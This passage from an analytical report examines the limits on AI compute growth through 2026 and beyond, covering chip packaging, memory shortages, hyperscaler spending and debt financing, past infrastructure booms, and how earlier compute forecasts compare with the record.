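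Chip packaging was the tightest limit at first. In mid-2023, SemiAnalysis' *AI expansion supply chain analysis* described TSMC placing rush orders for equipment while Samsung, Intel and others expanded competing methods. Based on the midpoints of outside estimates, TSMC's packaging capacity rose from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025, a 4.8-fold increase. Additions of AI compute grew about 6-fold over those two years, because each packaged wafer also carried more computing power.

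The packaging shortage has not ended. According to I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*, the research firm TrendForce expects it to ease slightly by 2027, as TSMC adds more than 60% to its capacity and some orders go to competitors. An increase of 60% over two years would be much slower than before. But if a Rubin chip takes up about as much of a wafer as a Blackwell, switching to Rubin multiplies the 8-bit compute per wafer by 3.5. Together, the two changes would allow compute to grow 5.6-fold in two years, or 2.4-fold a year. Packaging therefore limits how fast compute can grow, but the limit is close to the recent growth rate.

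Memory became the tighter limit during 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that the four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. By the end of 2025, HBM made up two thirds of the cost of a chip's components. Newer chips also carry more of it. Nvidia's B300, for example, has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 in the H200.

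Some of the HBM that American designers gained in 2025 had previously gone to China. Samsung alone shipped about seven million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new American export rules closed that market. Designers cannot repeat that gain, so further growth has to come from new production. Manufacturers could convert lines that make ordinary memory, but a gigabyte of HBM takes as much wafer capacity as three gigabytes of ordinary memory. A new factory takes about two years. The IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

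The supply of advanced processors is likely to tighten next. AI used 12% of advanced wafers in 2025. If its use doubled every year and total capacity did not grow, that share would reach 96% in 2028. TSMC is adding capacity, so the limit should come later. But Rubin and other new AI chips use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which many phones and PCs still use, so there could be a severe shortage of 3-nanometre capacity well before AI uses all the advanced wafers.

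### Whether the shortage will move from buildings to chips

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues suggest that the main shortage could move to memory and processors in 2027 and 2028. An estimate from outside analysts, cited by the IEA, supports this. It finds that production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can support at most around 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. If builders completed 50 GW of data centres in 2027, about half of that capacity would have no chips.

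That limit would hold the year's growth well below 2.5-fold. With 25 GW of servers, additions would grow only 1.4-fold if the chips were an even mix of Blackwell and Rubin, or about twofold if all were Rubin. A memory shortage would then lead to the low figure that Brad Gerstner predicted, although his doubt was about whether the buildings would be ready.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits the number of chips, not their power, so gigawatts are an awkward unit for measuring a memory shortage. If a Rubin chip has the same 288 gigabytes as a B300, the same supply of HBM provides about 3.5 times as much 8-bit compute when used in Rubin chips. That advantage shrinks if designers use more memory per chip. Nvidia's leading product is due to have more than 1,000 gigabytes by 2027, about 3.5 times as much as a B300. Designers could use less, but their chips would be worse at long agent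 sessions, one of the fastest-growing uses.

Nvidia's forecast suggests that 25 GW is too low, since the company probably wouldn't have raised its expected revenue growth to about 75% without enough memory on order. If compute per dollar also rises 30%, Nvidia's sales of compute would grow 2.3-fold. But some of the extra revenue may only cover higher memory prices, so growth of around twofold seems more likely.

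Prices should show whether the shortage has moved from data-centre space to chips. If it has, rents for empty data-centre space will fall while rents for chips stay high. If both fall together, weak demand is a better explanation than a lack of memory.

### Local opposition

Of 21 large AI sites under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people, according to Kauf. Residents object to their noise, water use and possible effect on electricity bills. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

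These votes will take years to affect the supply of compute. Large sites take so long to build that a ban on new projects would mainly reduce openings from 2029 onward. A measure that withdrew permits or tax breaks from unfinished sites would affect supply sooner.

Before the votes, in the second quarter of 2025, opposition had already blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion. At $38 billion per gigawatt including servers, that is about 2.6 GW of capacity, or about 8 GW if the $98 billion covers only land, buildings and utility works. Either amount is significant for one quarter, but a delayed project may still go ahead, and a developer turned away by one town can often build in another. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues argue that moratoriums matter less than people think. That is plausible while the bans are local, particularly as at least 37 states had tax incentives for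 data centres in late 2025.

Local bans therefore mostly delay construction. They would limit how fast capacity can grow if so many places adopted them that developers ran out of sites with spare grid capacity. A national ban would cap total American capacity, and other countries could not quickly make up the loss because they have a much smaller share of the world's AI compute.

### Whether high prices bring new supply

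The usual reply to such limits is that shortages raise prices, and high prices attract new supply. Packaging provides the strongest evidence for this. Analysts identified TSMC's CoWoS packaging as a bottleneck in 2023, buyers kept ordering, and TSMC nearly quintupled its capacity in two years. Although the shortage didn't end, compute kept growing about 2.5-fold a year.

Chip factories use helium for cooling and have no good substitute for it. In early 2026, the war in the Middle East temporarily cut off about a third of the world's supply. Chip makers drew on their stocks and on other suppliers, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue still more than doubled in the year to October. So a feared shortage can have little effect when companies hold reserves and the input is a small part of their costs.

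Memory supply has responded much more slowly. Prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and inventories fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks, but manufacturers cannot end the shortage until their new factories open. Higher prices may still bring enough supply by 2028, but they did not do so in time for buyers who needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026.

Gas turbines show the weakest supply response so far. Orders jumped in 2025, yet *The IEA Weighs in* reports that makers of equipment such as turbines and transformers are planning modest expansions of existing factories and few new ones. This caution is reasonable because a turbine factory has to earn money for decades, and manufacturers would be left with idle plant if the surge in orders proved temporary. Doubts about how long the boom will last can therefore slow it, even if demand later turns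 out to be strong.

Buyers can overcome that reluctance by taking on some of the risk. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines that print the circuits. A manufacturer with such an agreement has less to lose in a slump and can build sooner. The buyers would bear more of the loss instead, and would have to pay years before the extra memory arrived.

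## Investment accounts and earlier building booms: can the spending continue

Large customers can overcome shortages by paying suppliers in advance, but only while they have the money. Until recently, the hyperscalers paid for most of their data centres with cash from their businesses, but in 2026 their spending exceeded the cash those businesses generated.

### Spending up to the autumn of 2026

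In 2025 the capital spending of five hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent company, Alphabet) passed $400 billion, over four times the roughly $97 billion they spent in 2020, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). Van Nieuwerburgh, of Columbia Business School, wrote the paper for a Brookings conference in September and expected the 2026 total to exceed $800 billion. That would double spending in one year, after growth of about a third a year from 2020 to 2025.

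*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the quarterly accounts of the same companies except Oracle. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than in the second. Microsoft's quarterly figure and growth rate in the table are calculated by subtracting the other three companies' spending from the totals.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth in a year | Guidance for 2026 in January | Guidance in October |
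|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $79 billion | 118% | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51 billion | 114% | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion | about 30% | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | 80% | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| All four | $210 billion | 84% | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's October figure was $5 billion lower than its July figure because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late, so the drop is weak evidence of a change in demand.

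The four had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so their guidance leaves $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, about the same as the third. This may understate fourth-quarter spending, because Fitzgerald counts finance leases (long leases that accountants treat like purchases), while Amazon's guidance covers only cash spending. Google's guidance alone implies a rise from $51 billion to at least $63 billion.

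The companies have not given figures for their 2027 spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Google expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely, which would be 37% more than in 2026. If a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, the compute they buy would still grow about 1.8-fold (1.37 × 1.3), but that is well below the recent 2.5-fold. Nvidia forecasts about 75% revenue growth in its next fiscal year, which is hard to reconcile with 37% growth in spending by its largest customers. Either other buyers' spending will have to grow much faster, or Fitzgerald's figure is too low.

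### When spending outgrows cash flow

Free cash flow is the cash a business earns from its operations minus its capex. The four companies' combined free cash flow was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $151 billion in the year to June and $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Google's shortfall of $9.1 billion partly reflected unusual items, including a European fine and a stock of TPUs that it was preparing to sell. But another fall as large as the one between the June and September figures would make the combined total negative.

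A company in that position can borrow, sell shares or let somebody else own the buildings. In the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) expected AI firms to depend increasingly on debt because of the size of the planned investment. How much outside money they need depends on how fast capex grows relative to operating cash flow. The table assumes that capex and operating cash flow for the five hyperscalers are both $800 billion in 2026, and that operating cash flow then grows 20% a year. It excludes dividends and share buybacks, which would increase the need for outside money.

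| Yearly growth of capex | Growth of compute bought | Outside money in 2027 | In 2028 | In 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3-fold | none | none | none |
| 20% | 1.6-fold | none | none | none |
| 37% | 1.8-fold | $0.14 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.67 trillion |
| 70% | 2.2-fold | $0.40 trillion | $1.16 trillion | $2.55 trillion |
| 92% | 2.5-fold | $0.58 trillion | $1.80 trillion | $4.28 trillion |

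In the last row, the compute added each year stays on its recent trend, which would require about $2.4 trillion of outside money in 2027 and 2028 alone. Morgan Stanley expected in 2025 that lenders would provide about $1.15 trillion for the hyperscalers' expansion over the four years from 2025 to 2028. Growth of 37% would require about $0.5 trillion of outside money in 2027 and 2028, which looks manageable.

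The result depends heavily on how fast cash flow grows. If cash flow grew 40% a year instead of 20%, capex could grow 37% a year without any outside money. The scenario in the last row would still require $1.8 trillion of outside money by the end of 2028. Companies could therefore fund a slower expansion themselves if revenue grows fast enough, but continuing at the recent pace would require far more borrowing under either assumption.

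### The $10 trillion estimate

Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast for the United States starts from the cost of a typical 200-megawatt campus. The buildings cost $2.2 billion, the power connection $0.4 billion and the computing equipment $5.6 billion. The total is $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt, counting the power used for cooling. Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion is per gigawatt of IT power alone, and on that basis Van Nieuwerburgh's figure would be about $49 billion.

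The second step is to estimate how much developers will build. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) gives the breakdown:

- 183 GW opens between 2025 and 2032;
- 117 GW opens later;
- 227 GW is never completed.

Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that the cost per gigawatt rises 4% a year. If the 183 GW opened at an even pace, it would cost about $8.6 trillion. Work before 2033 on the later projects presumably accounts for most of the rest of his $10.3 trillion total. That total averages about $1.3 trillion a year over eight years, or 3.63% of American GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings, in an interview translated by 许 in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*, that the share would still be about 3% even if AI raised real growth to 4% a year.

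The share of projects that developers complete matters more. Van Nieuwerburgh expects 57% of the capacity to open eventually, whereas the Uptime Institute expects only a quarter of the planned power at very large campuses to come into use. A quarter of the same 527 GW would be 132 GW, less than the 183 GW Van Nieuwerburgh expects by 2032 alone. But his 183 GW averages only 23 GW a year, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect more than twice that worldwide in 2027. If they are right, American building could level off soon afterwards and still reach his total.

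Despite its size, the forecast also implies that compute would grow more slowly than it has recently. The five hyperscalers' capex is a rough proxy for American AI investment, although it includes spending abroad and on things other than AI, and leaves out smaller companies. By that measure, about $1.2 trillion of the $10.3 trillion falls in 2025 and 2026. Spending the other $9.1 trillion by 2032 requires spending to grow about 19% a year, so the compute added each year would be about 1.5 times the amount added the year before.

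Aaron Klein, a senior fellow at Brookings, asked in the interview why the cost of a campus does not fall as chips improve. Van Nieuwerburgh replied that he measures campuses in megawatts rather than in computing power. The nearly flat cost of chips per watt supports that choice.

### How outside investors pay for data centres

Van Nieuwerburgh describes hyperscalers shifting from owning their data centres to renting them from investors. One project often combines the main arrangements.

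| Form | How it works | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | A developer owns the building and a hyperscaler pays rent | The tenant leaves when the lease ends |
| Joint venture | A technology company and an investor share ownership | The investor depends on a single tenant |
| Special-purpose company | A separate company owns one project and borrows against it | Heavy debt that the tenant's accounts may not show |
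| Private credit | Investment funds lend directly instead of banks | Outsiders cannot easily see who would bear a loss |
| Securitisation | A lender bundles loans and sells claims on the bundle | The lender has less reason to check each loan |
| Equipment loan | The borrower pledges chips as security | The chips may lose value faster than the borrower repays |

If demand fell, hyperscalers could leave the data halls they lease and move the work to buildings they own, so the landlords and their lenders would suffer first. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and could not easily borrow on this scale themselves. When they rent from a hyperscaler, they are in effect using its credit.

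In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh describes how Meta financed its Hyperion campus. Meta first owned the whole project, then sold 80% of it to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. In October 2025 their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion against assets of about $30 billion. Meta will be the only tenant. To give the lenders 20 years of reliable rent while keeping the option to leave, it signed five consecutive four-year leases, running from 2029 to 2049. Whenever one ends, Meta can give up part of the campus, but it must pay the difference if that part sells for less than a guaranteed minimum.

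Debt funds 90% of the project, so a 10% fall in its value would wipe out the owners' stake. The expected income is about 1.15 times the debt payments, so a drop of more than 13% would leave too little to pay the lenders. The lenders have accepted this thin margin because of Meta's promises, and the bonds' credit rating is only one notch below Meta's.

Meta's balance sheet includes neither the future rents nor the guarantee, although Meta will certainly have to pay one or the other. American accounting rules require a company to record such an obligation only if it is probable, which Van Nieuwerburgh takes to mean at least 70% likely. If Meta had a 60% chance of renewing a lease and a 40% chance of leaving, it would not have to record either payment. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, counted about $970 billion of lease commitments at the hyperscalers, of which $660 billion did not appear on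 their balance sheets. Reported debt is therefore a poor guide to how much more spending these companies can afford to commit to.

Beignet pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. The difference comes to more than $5 billion over the life of the debt, and Meta will pay it through higher rents. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts the extra cost because investors value it as a software company and might pay less for its shares if it looked like an owner of heavy infrastructure.

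The $30 billion seems to cover only Hyperion's long-lived buildings and power equipment. It comes to $15 billion per gigawatt for the planned 2 GW, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $13 billion for buildings and power. At his prices, the computing equipment would cost another $56 billion. If demand weakened before the campus opened, Meta could leave halls empty and save most of that money, so financing the buildings does not guarantee that anyone will fill them with chips.

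### How much debt there is, and who holds it

By December 2025, American data-centre credit deals for the year had reached at least $175 billion, according to Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025). Scott Wilcoxen of JPMorgan Chase told the magazine that the amounts had become too large for any one part of the credit market. In the interview, Van Nieuwerburgh gave a far higher preliminary count of about $1.4 trillion of debt in structures like Hyperion's, roughly half of it held by banks. The two totals probably cover very different sets of loans, and the gap between them shows how hard the debt is to measure. Gomes (2026), in *The Fed doesn’t know who’s financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, makes the same complaint about the information available to the Federal Reserve.

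Klein compared these companies with the investment vehicles that helped spread the 2008 financial crisis. Those vehicles borrowed for short periods to hold long-term mortgages, and collapsed when lenders refused to renew the loans. Van Nieuwerburgh sees some similarity but points out that Hyperion's debt is long-term, like the asset it pays for. He thinks nobody can yet tell whether a slump would resemble 2001, when shares crashed but the banks survived, or 2008, when losses at banks cut off credit to the whole economy.

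After a slump like that of 2001, hyperscalers with profitable older businesses could keep adding compute on a smaller scale, but a banking crisis could stop even data-centre projects whose customers were ready to pay.

### Whether revenue can repay the investment

Suppose two thirds of one year's $800 billion capex goes to equipment that lasts five years and one third to buildings and power that last 20, and investors want a return of 8% a year. To repay the capex with that return, the equipment must earn about $134 billion a year and the buildings and power $27 billion, or $161 billion together, after electricity, staff and other running costs. If capex stayed at $800 billion for five years, the required earnings would rise to about $800 billion a year. That is roughly as much cash as all five companies' businesses generated in 2026, although some of their capex has nothing to do with AI.

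OpenAI and Anthropic, the two fastest-growing customers, pay for only a small part of this spending so far. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 and Anthropic was on course for about $30 billion, which together is a tenth of the hyperscalers' capex. Both have relied on investors' money to grow, and some of those investors also sell them compute. A loss of investor confidence could therefore reduce the developers' funds and the hyperscalers' revenue at the same time.

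Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise, an American think tank, made a version of this argument in November 2025. His paper "Bubble or Nothing" described cash flows too small to cover debts, chips that were losing value as collateral, and companies whose finances depended on one another's growth. Six months later, according to PREA, an American association of property investors, he was less worried about when large debts would fall due, as borrowers had found new ways to raise money. That makes a sudden stop less likely, but the debts still have to be repaid.

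The case for continued growth begins with revenue. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that its cloud business, AWS, could grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. In the cash-flow example above, the hyperscalers could pay for moderate expansion themselves at 40% growth. Amazon made this forecast while defending its spending, and the accompanying results disappointed investors. Orders provide some support for the forecast, since AWS has said that it is sold out into 2028, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026).

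Signed contracts make a sudden fall in spending in 2027 less likely. At the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations. The purchases alone are more than four and a half times its 2026 capex, though they include energy and inventory for resale. Anthropic has commitments of $895 billion, but it can meet them only if its revenue keeps growing fast. The two companies' totals cannot be added together, because when Anthropic orders capacity from Google and Google orders the chips, the same servers can appear in both.

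Anthropic's experience suggests that money is available for now. In November 2025 it was small compared with the hyperscalers, but within a year it had arranged many gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses this case to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the leading developers. It made that argument in August, before the fall in share prices, and one very successful company is a favourable example.

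Meta says its new agent, Muse, is "very compute-intensive to run" and will become profitable only at a larger scale. Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as efficient within a year. If it succeeds, the same chips could handle ten times as much use, and Meta would need many more customers to justify its planned capacity.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses the investment expected through 2027 to estimate what investors must believe about the whole economy. In its model, productivity occasionally jumps, and explaining that investment requires a jump that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. Wachter and Wachter then allow a 50% chance of another such jump in each of two years. Under these assumptions, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030, and the AI sector makes up between 8%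 and 39% of the economy that year.

This estimate supports continued spending only if the companies have judged demand correctly. Wachter and Wachter assume that the hyperscalers risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits rise in line with their investment, then calculate the growth that would justify that investment. If the companies have overestimated demand, the growth forecast will be too high as well. At the low end of the range, an extra 5 percentage points of growth by 2030 might justify today's investment but not several more years of rapid increases.

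### The fall in AI shares

Share prices fell sharply soon after the October results. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Investors worried about financing, the return on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm election victory would slow data-centre construction, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026).

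Chip makers' shares fell further, with their main index losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). After another drop on 4 December, the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). That was within 1% of its level a month earlier, so most of the Nasdaq's fall had happened by early November.

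Lower share prices matter most to companies that need to sell shares. Meta was selling $35 billion of stock in October as part of a $60 billion plan, according to Second Order by TKN. If a company's share price falls 12%, it must issue about 14% more shares to raise the same amount. OpenAI and Anthropic could also raise less than they hoped from their planned share listings.

The fall in share prices could also reduce the hyperscalers' cash flow. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, writes that lower share prices make households poorer and could reduce their spending. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and Amazon earns much of its revenue from retail, so a weaker economy would leave all three with less to invest.

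The hyperscalers' published plans do not yet reflect any of this. The companies gave their guidance at the end of October, before the sharpest fall, and will next report early in 2027. Microsoft's $5 billion reduction also came before that fall and had a different cause. Later evidence from the chip market is mixed. Nvidia raised its forecast, but SpaceX reportedly cut rents. A change of plan would probably appear first in capex guidance for 2027 and in construction starts.

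### Railways, electrification and fibre

Van Nieuwerburgh compares earlier building booms by the average share of American GDP that went into construction each year. He revised most of his historical figures between March and September 2026.

| Boom | March draft | September estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Canals | | 0.66% |
| Railways | 2.4% | 2.24% |
| Electrification | 1.1% | about 0.5% |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% | about 1.1% |
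| Telecoms and fibre | 0.8% | 1.10% |
| AI data centres, 2025–2032 | 2.8% | 3.63% |

These comparisons are rough, because the estimate for electrification fell by half and the one for telecoms rose by more than a third. Van Nieuwerburgh acknowledges that the historical figures rest on different definitions and that the railway figure leaves out locomotives and wagons. The last row is a forecast, while the others show what companies and governments spent.

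Railway investment exceeded 4% of GDP in some years, well above its average. The five hyperscalers' 2026 capex equals about 2.5% of American GDP, which is close to the railway average. To reach Van Nieuwerburgh's average of 3.63%, AI investment would have to run at a little over 4% from 2027 to 2032, matching the railways' best years for six years in a row.

American railway companies had about 53,000 miles of line in 1870 and three times as much in 1890. Construction slumped after the financial panic of 1873 and then rose to a new record, with almost 13,000 miles built in 1887. After the panic of 1893, the owners of about a quarter of the network went bankrupt, and by 1895 companies were adding fewer than 2,000 miles a year. The trains kept running under new owners or court supervision. Freight traffic nearly doubled during the 1890s, and the network kept growing slowly until 1916.

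Railway building went through a slump in 1873, but its largest decade came after the mid-1870s, so a slump does not necessarily mean that a boom has ended.

Electrification was steadier. About a third of American homes had electricity in 1920 and two thirds in 1930. Power companies then cut construction sharply in the Depression, which also brought down some of the most heavily indebted groups. Electricity output fell about 15% between 1929 and 1932 but had passed its earlier peak by 1935. The whole economy collapsed in those years, so overbuilding explains only part of the fall in investment.

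The telecoms boom of the late 1990s is the closest precedent in technology and the worst for investors. Companies laid fibre based on claims that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12-fold a year, when it was actually doubling about once a year. Engineers also learned to send many signals through one fibre using different colours of light, which multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground. Telecoms investment in the United States roughly halved between 2000 and 2003, and WorldCom, one of the largest operators, went bankrupt in 2002. At the low point, only a few per cent of long-distance fibre carried any traffic. Internet use kept growing through the slump, and much of the spare fibre eventually proved useful.

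Older AI chips were still renting for high prices in the autumn of 2026, whereas most of the fibre laid in the boom had never carried a signal. But two mistakes from that boom could recur. Forecasts that extend tenfold growth in tokens could prove as wrong as the claims about internet traffic, and better software or chips could increase the output of existing sites faster than demand grows.

In all three cases, spending eventually fell sharply, while use of what companies had built recovered or kept rising. But the sample is biased. Historians call something a boom because it ended, so a list of booms leaves out industries whose investment grew for decades without a collapse. The three cases are therefore better evidence about what follows a peak than about when one will come.

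### Chips age faster than track

Railway lines and fibre can stay useful for decades, but AI chips last about five to nine years, so an AI slump is more damaging to investors than a slump in railways or fibre. A railway built ten years too early could still serve later traffic, even if its first owners lost their money. Most of the chips bought in 2026 will be out of use by 2036. Only the buildings and power equipment, about a third of the cost, will remain for later users, and they may need expensive changes to suit newer chips.

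Because chips have a short life, a slump in the chip industry should be shorter than the one in fibre. Spare fibre held down prices and orders for years because it did not wear out. A surplus of chips would shrink as owners retired them, and replacement would bring back some demand even if the total stock never grew again.

Replacing old hardware would not bring back all the spending, though. If compute per dollar rises 30% a year, the compute that a company bought for $100 in 2026 will cost about $27 in 2031 (100 ÷ 1.3⁵). Companies could then keep their total compute steady on roughly a quarter of their 2026 spending, which would be a deep slump for chip makers.

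## Published forecasts: what was predicted and how it compares with the record

Earlier booms are a poor guide to when this one might peak. Several forecasters have instead projected AI compute year by year, and the oldest projections, now more than two years old, can be checked against the record.

Forecasters mainly use four methods. The simplest is to extend a trend, which works until whatever drove the trend runs out. The second is to add up known projects, as SemiAnalysis did for 2027, but construction records cover only the next two or three years. The third is to estimate how much power, memory or chip-making capacity could exist by a certain year, which gives a ceiling, though companies may build less. The fourth is to model how much investment would be worthwhile, given assumptions about what AI will earn. One such model, GATE, puts the best amount to invest in AI today at $25 trillion.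 Epoch AI doubts that result in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, because investors who are unsure of the returns prefer to spend in stages.

### Aschenbrenner's trend lines

The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about 3.2-fold a year when Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. Its section *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* extends that trend to 2030, when a single training cluster would have 100 million H100-equivalents, draw 100 GW and cost more than $1 trillion. Aschenbrenner assumed that total AI investment would double every year.

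| Measure | Forecast for 2026 | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster | about 1 million H100e | 1.48 million at Colossus 2 in November |
| Power of that cluster | about 1 GW | over 1 GW since June |
| AI chips shipped in the year | tens of millions of H100e | about 33 million, if additions grew 2.5-fold |
| World AI investment | about $500 billion | about $1 trillion |
| Electricity for AI, as a share of US output | 5% | about 5.5%, if use grew 50% again |
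| Largest training run | 100 times GPT-4 | 45 times GPT-4 |

The investment figure in the last column comes from Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). The bank starts from the $794 billion that analysts expect American hyperscalers to spend, subtracts their 2022 spending, which it treats as unrelated to AI, and adds spending from other companies and countries. It places $581 billion of the resulting $1 trillion in the United States.

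The hardware forecasts held up well, although "tens of millions" of chips is vague enough to fit almost any outcome. The training forecast was too high. Aschenbrenner was describing clusters that would train a single model, and the cluster that trained GPT-6 Astra had only about 250,000 H100e. Companies built the big sites on time but also used them for other things. Investment reached $1 trillion one year earlier than Aschenbrenner expected.

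The forecast for 2028 of a cluster with 10 million H100 equivalents is about twice what Epoch AI projects for the largest site at the end of that year. The forecast of $2 trillion in total investment in 2028 no longer looks extreme, since Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to reach 1.4% of world output by then, or roughly $1.7 trillion.

### Epoch AI's limits for 2030

Training compute was growing about fourfold a year when Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* (2024). The paper estimated how large a training run could be by 2030, given limits on power, chips, training data and latency (the time chips lose waiting for signals from one another). It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible by then. It estimated that between 20 million and 400 million H100-equivalent chips would be available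 for such a run.

Growth has been slower than fourfold a year since then. The largest training runs have grown threefold a year since GPT-4, and they would have to grow 3.5-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra to reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2030. At threefold growth they would reach about half that size.

But *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* is about what is feasible, and its conclusion about chips still looks right. A four-month run of that size, at a third of the chips' rated 8-bit speed, would need about 29 million H100e. That is a tenth of the stock that would exist in 2030 even if spending stayed at its 2026 level. This doesn't show that a developer would want to use so many chips on one model.

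### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which estimated the hardware behind the scenario, projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow tenfold, from 10 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. Each year, chips would become 1.35 times as efficient and factories would produce 1.65 times as much chip area, which together give growth of about 2.25-fold a year.

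Dean's unit is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number. For most chips this gives about the same result as counting 8-bit operations, so the figures below are comparable. The 2026 entries for chips assume that additions grew 2.5-fold.

| Measure | Forecast | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Added in 2025 | 11 million H100e | 13 million |
| Stock at end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
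| Added in 2026 | 25 million | about 33 million |
| Stock at end of 2026 | 40 million | about 52 million |
| Power at end of 2025 | 15 GW | over 20 GW |
| World spending on AI data centres in 2026 | $600 billion | about $1 trillion |
| Leading developer's compute bill, 2025 | $16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Leading developer's compute bill, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion planned |

Dean's 2025 figures for chips match the record as closely as anyone can measure, since most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. Dean's forecast for 2026 was too cautious. It assumed that packaging and high-bandwidth memory would limit growth in chip production to 1.65-fold a year, but TSMC's packaging capacity grew almost 1.9-fold in 2025.

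The forecast was less accurate on power. Dean estimated 15 GW for 18 million H100e, but even the 15 million reported in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* would need over 20 GW, including servers and cooling.

The projected training runs were much too large. Dean expected a run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations to finish by February 2026. The largest known run, GPT-6 Astra, appeared seven months later and used less than a quarter as many operations. The forecast allocated 40% of the leading developer's compute to training and only about 5% to research experiments. In practice, experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute, and the GPT-6 Astra run needed only a few per cent of the company's total compute for a year. A forecast can therefore be accurate about the world's supply of chips but poor on how developers will use them.

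The headline forecast of 100 million H100e by the end of 2027 now looks likely to be reached, and is probably too low. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will pass 100 million around September 2027. Even if spending stays flat, it would reach about 95 million by the end of that year.

### Forecasts of an early peak

Some forecasters erred on the low side. In 2025 the research firm Omdia expected sales of AI chips for data centres to rise from $207 billion that year to only $286 billion in 2030, or about 7% a year. It also expected AI's share of data-centre spending to peak in 2026. Nvidia alone took in $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026, an annual rate of $430 billion. Some of that revenue came from networking equipment, but not nearly enough to explain the gap.

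*What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028* (2025), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, also has a low estimate, at 64.8 million H100e. If the stock was 52 million at the end of 2026, additions would have to fall by more than 60% in 2027 for that to be right. Only three people had contributed, so the estimate is weak evidence.

These forecasts were far off because they predicted a peak too soon. Their failure is not evidence that growth will continue, because forecasts of a peak will look wrong every year until the peak comes.

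### The argument for a slowdown around 2028 to 2030

Companies could multiply their AI spending quickly while it was small, but it cannot keep doubling once it is a noticeable share of the economy. Aschenbrenner argues this in the same essay as the trillion-dollar forecast. He says a cluster costing between $100 billion and $1 trillion is close to the most that companies, or even whole economies, can afford, and that after that spending can grow only about as fast as GDP.

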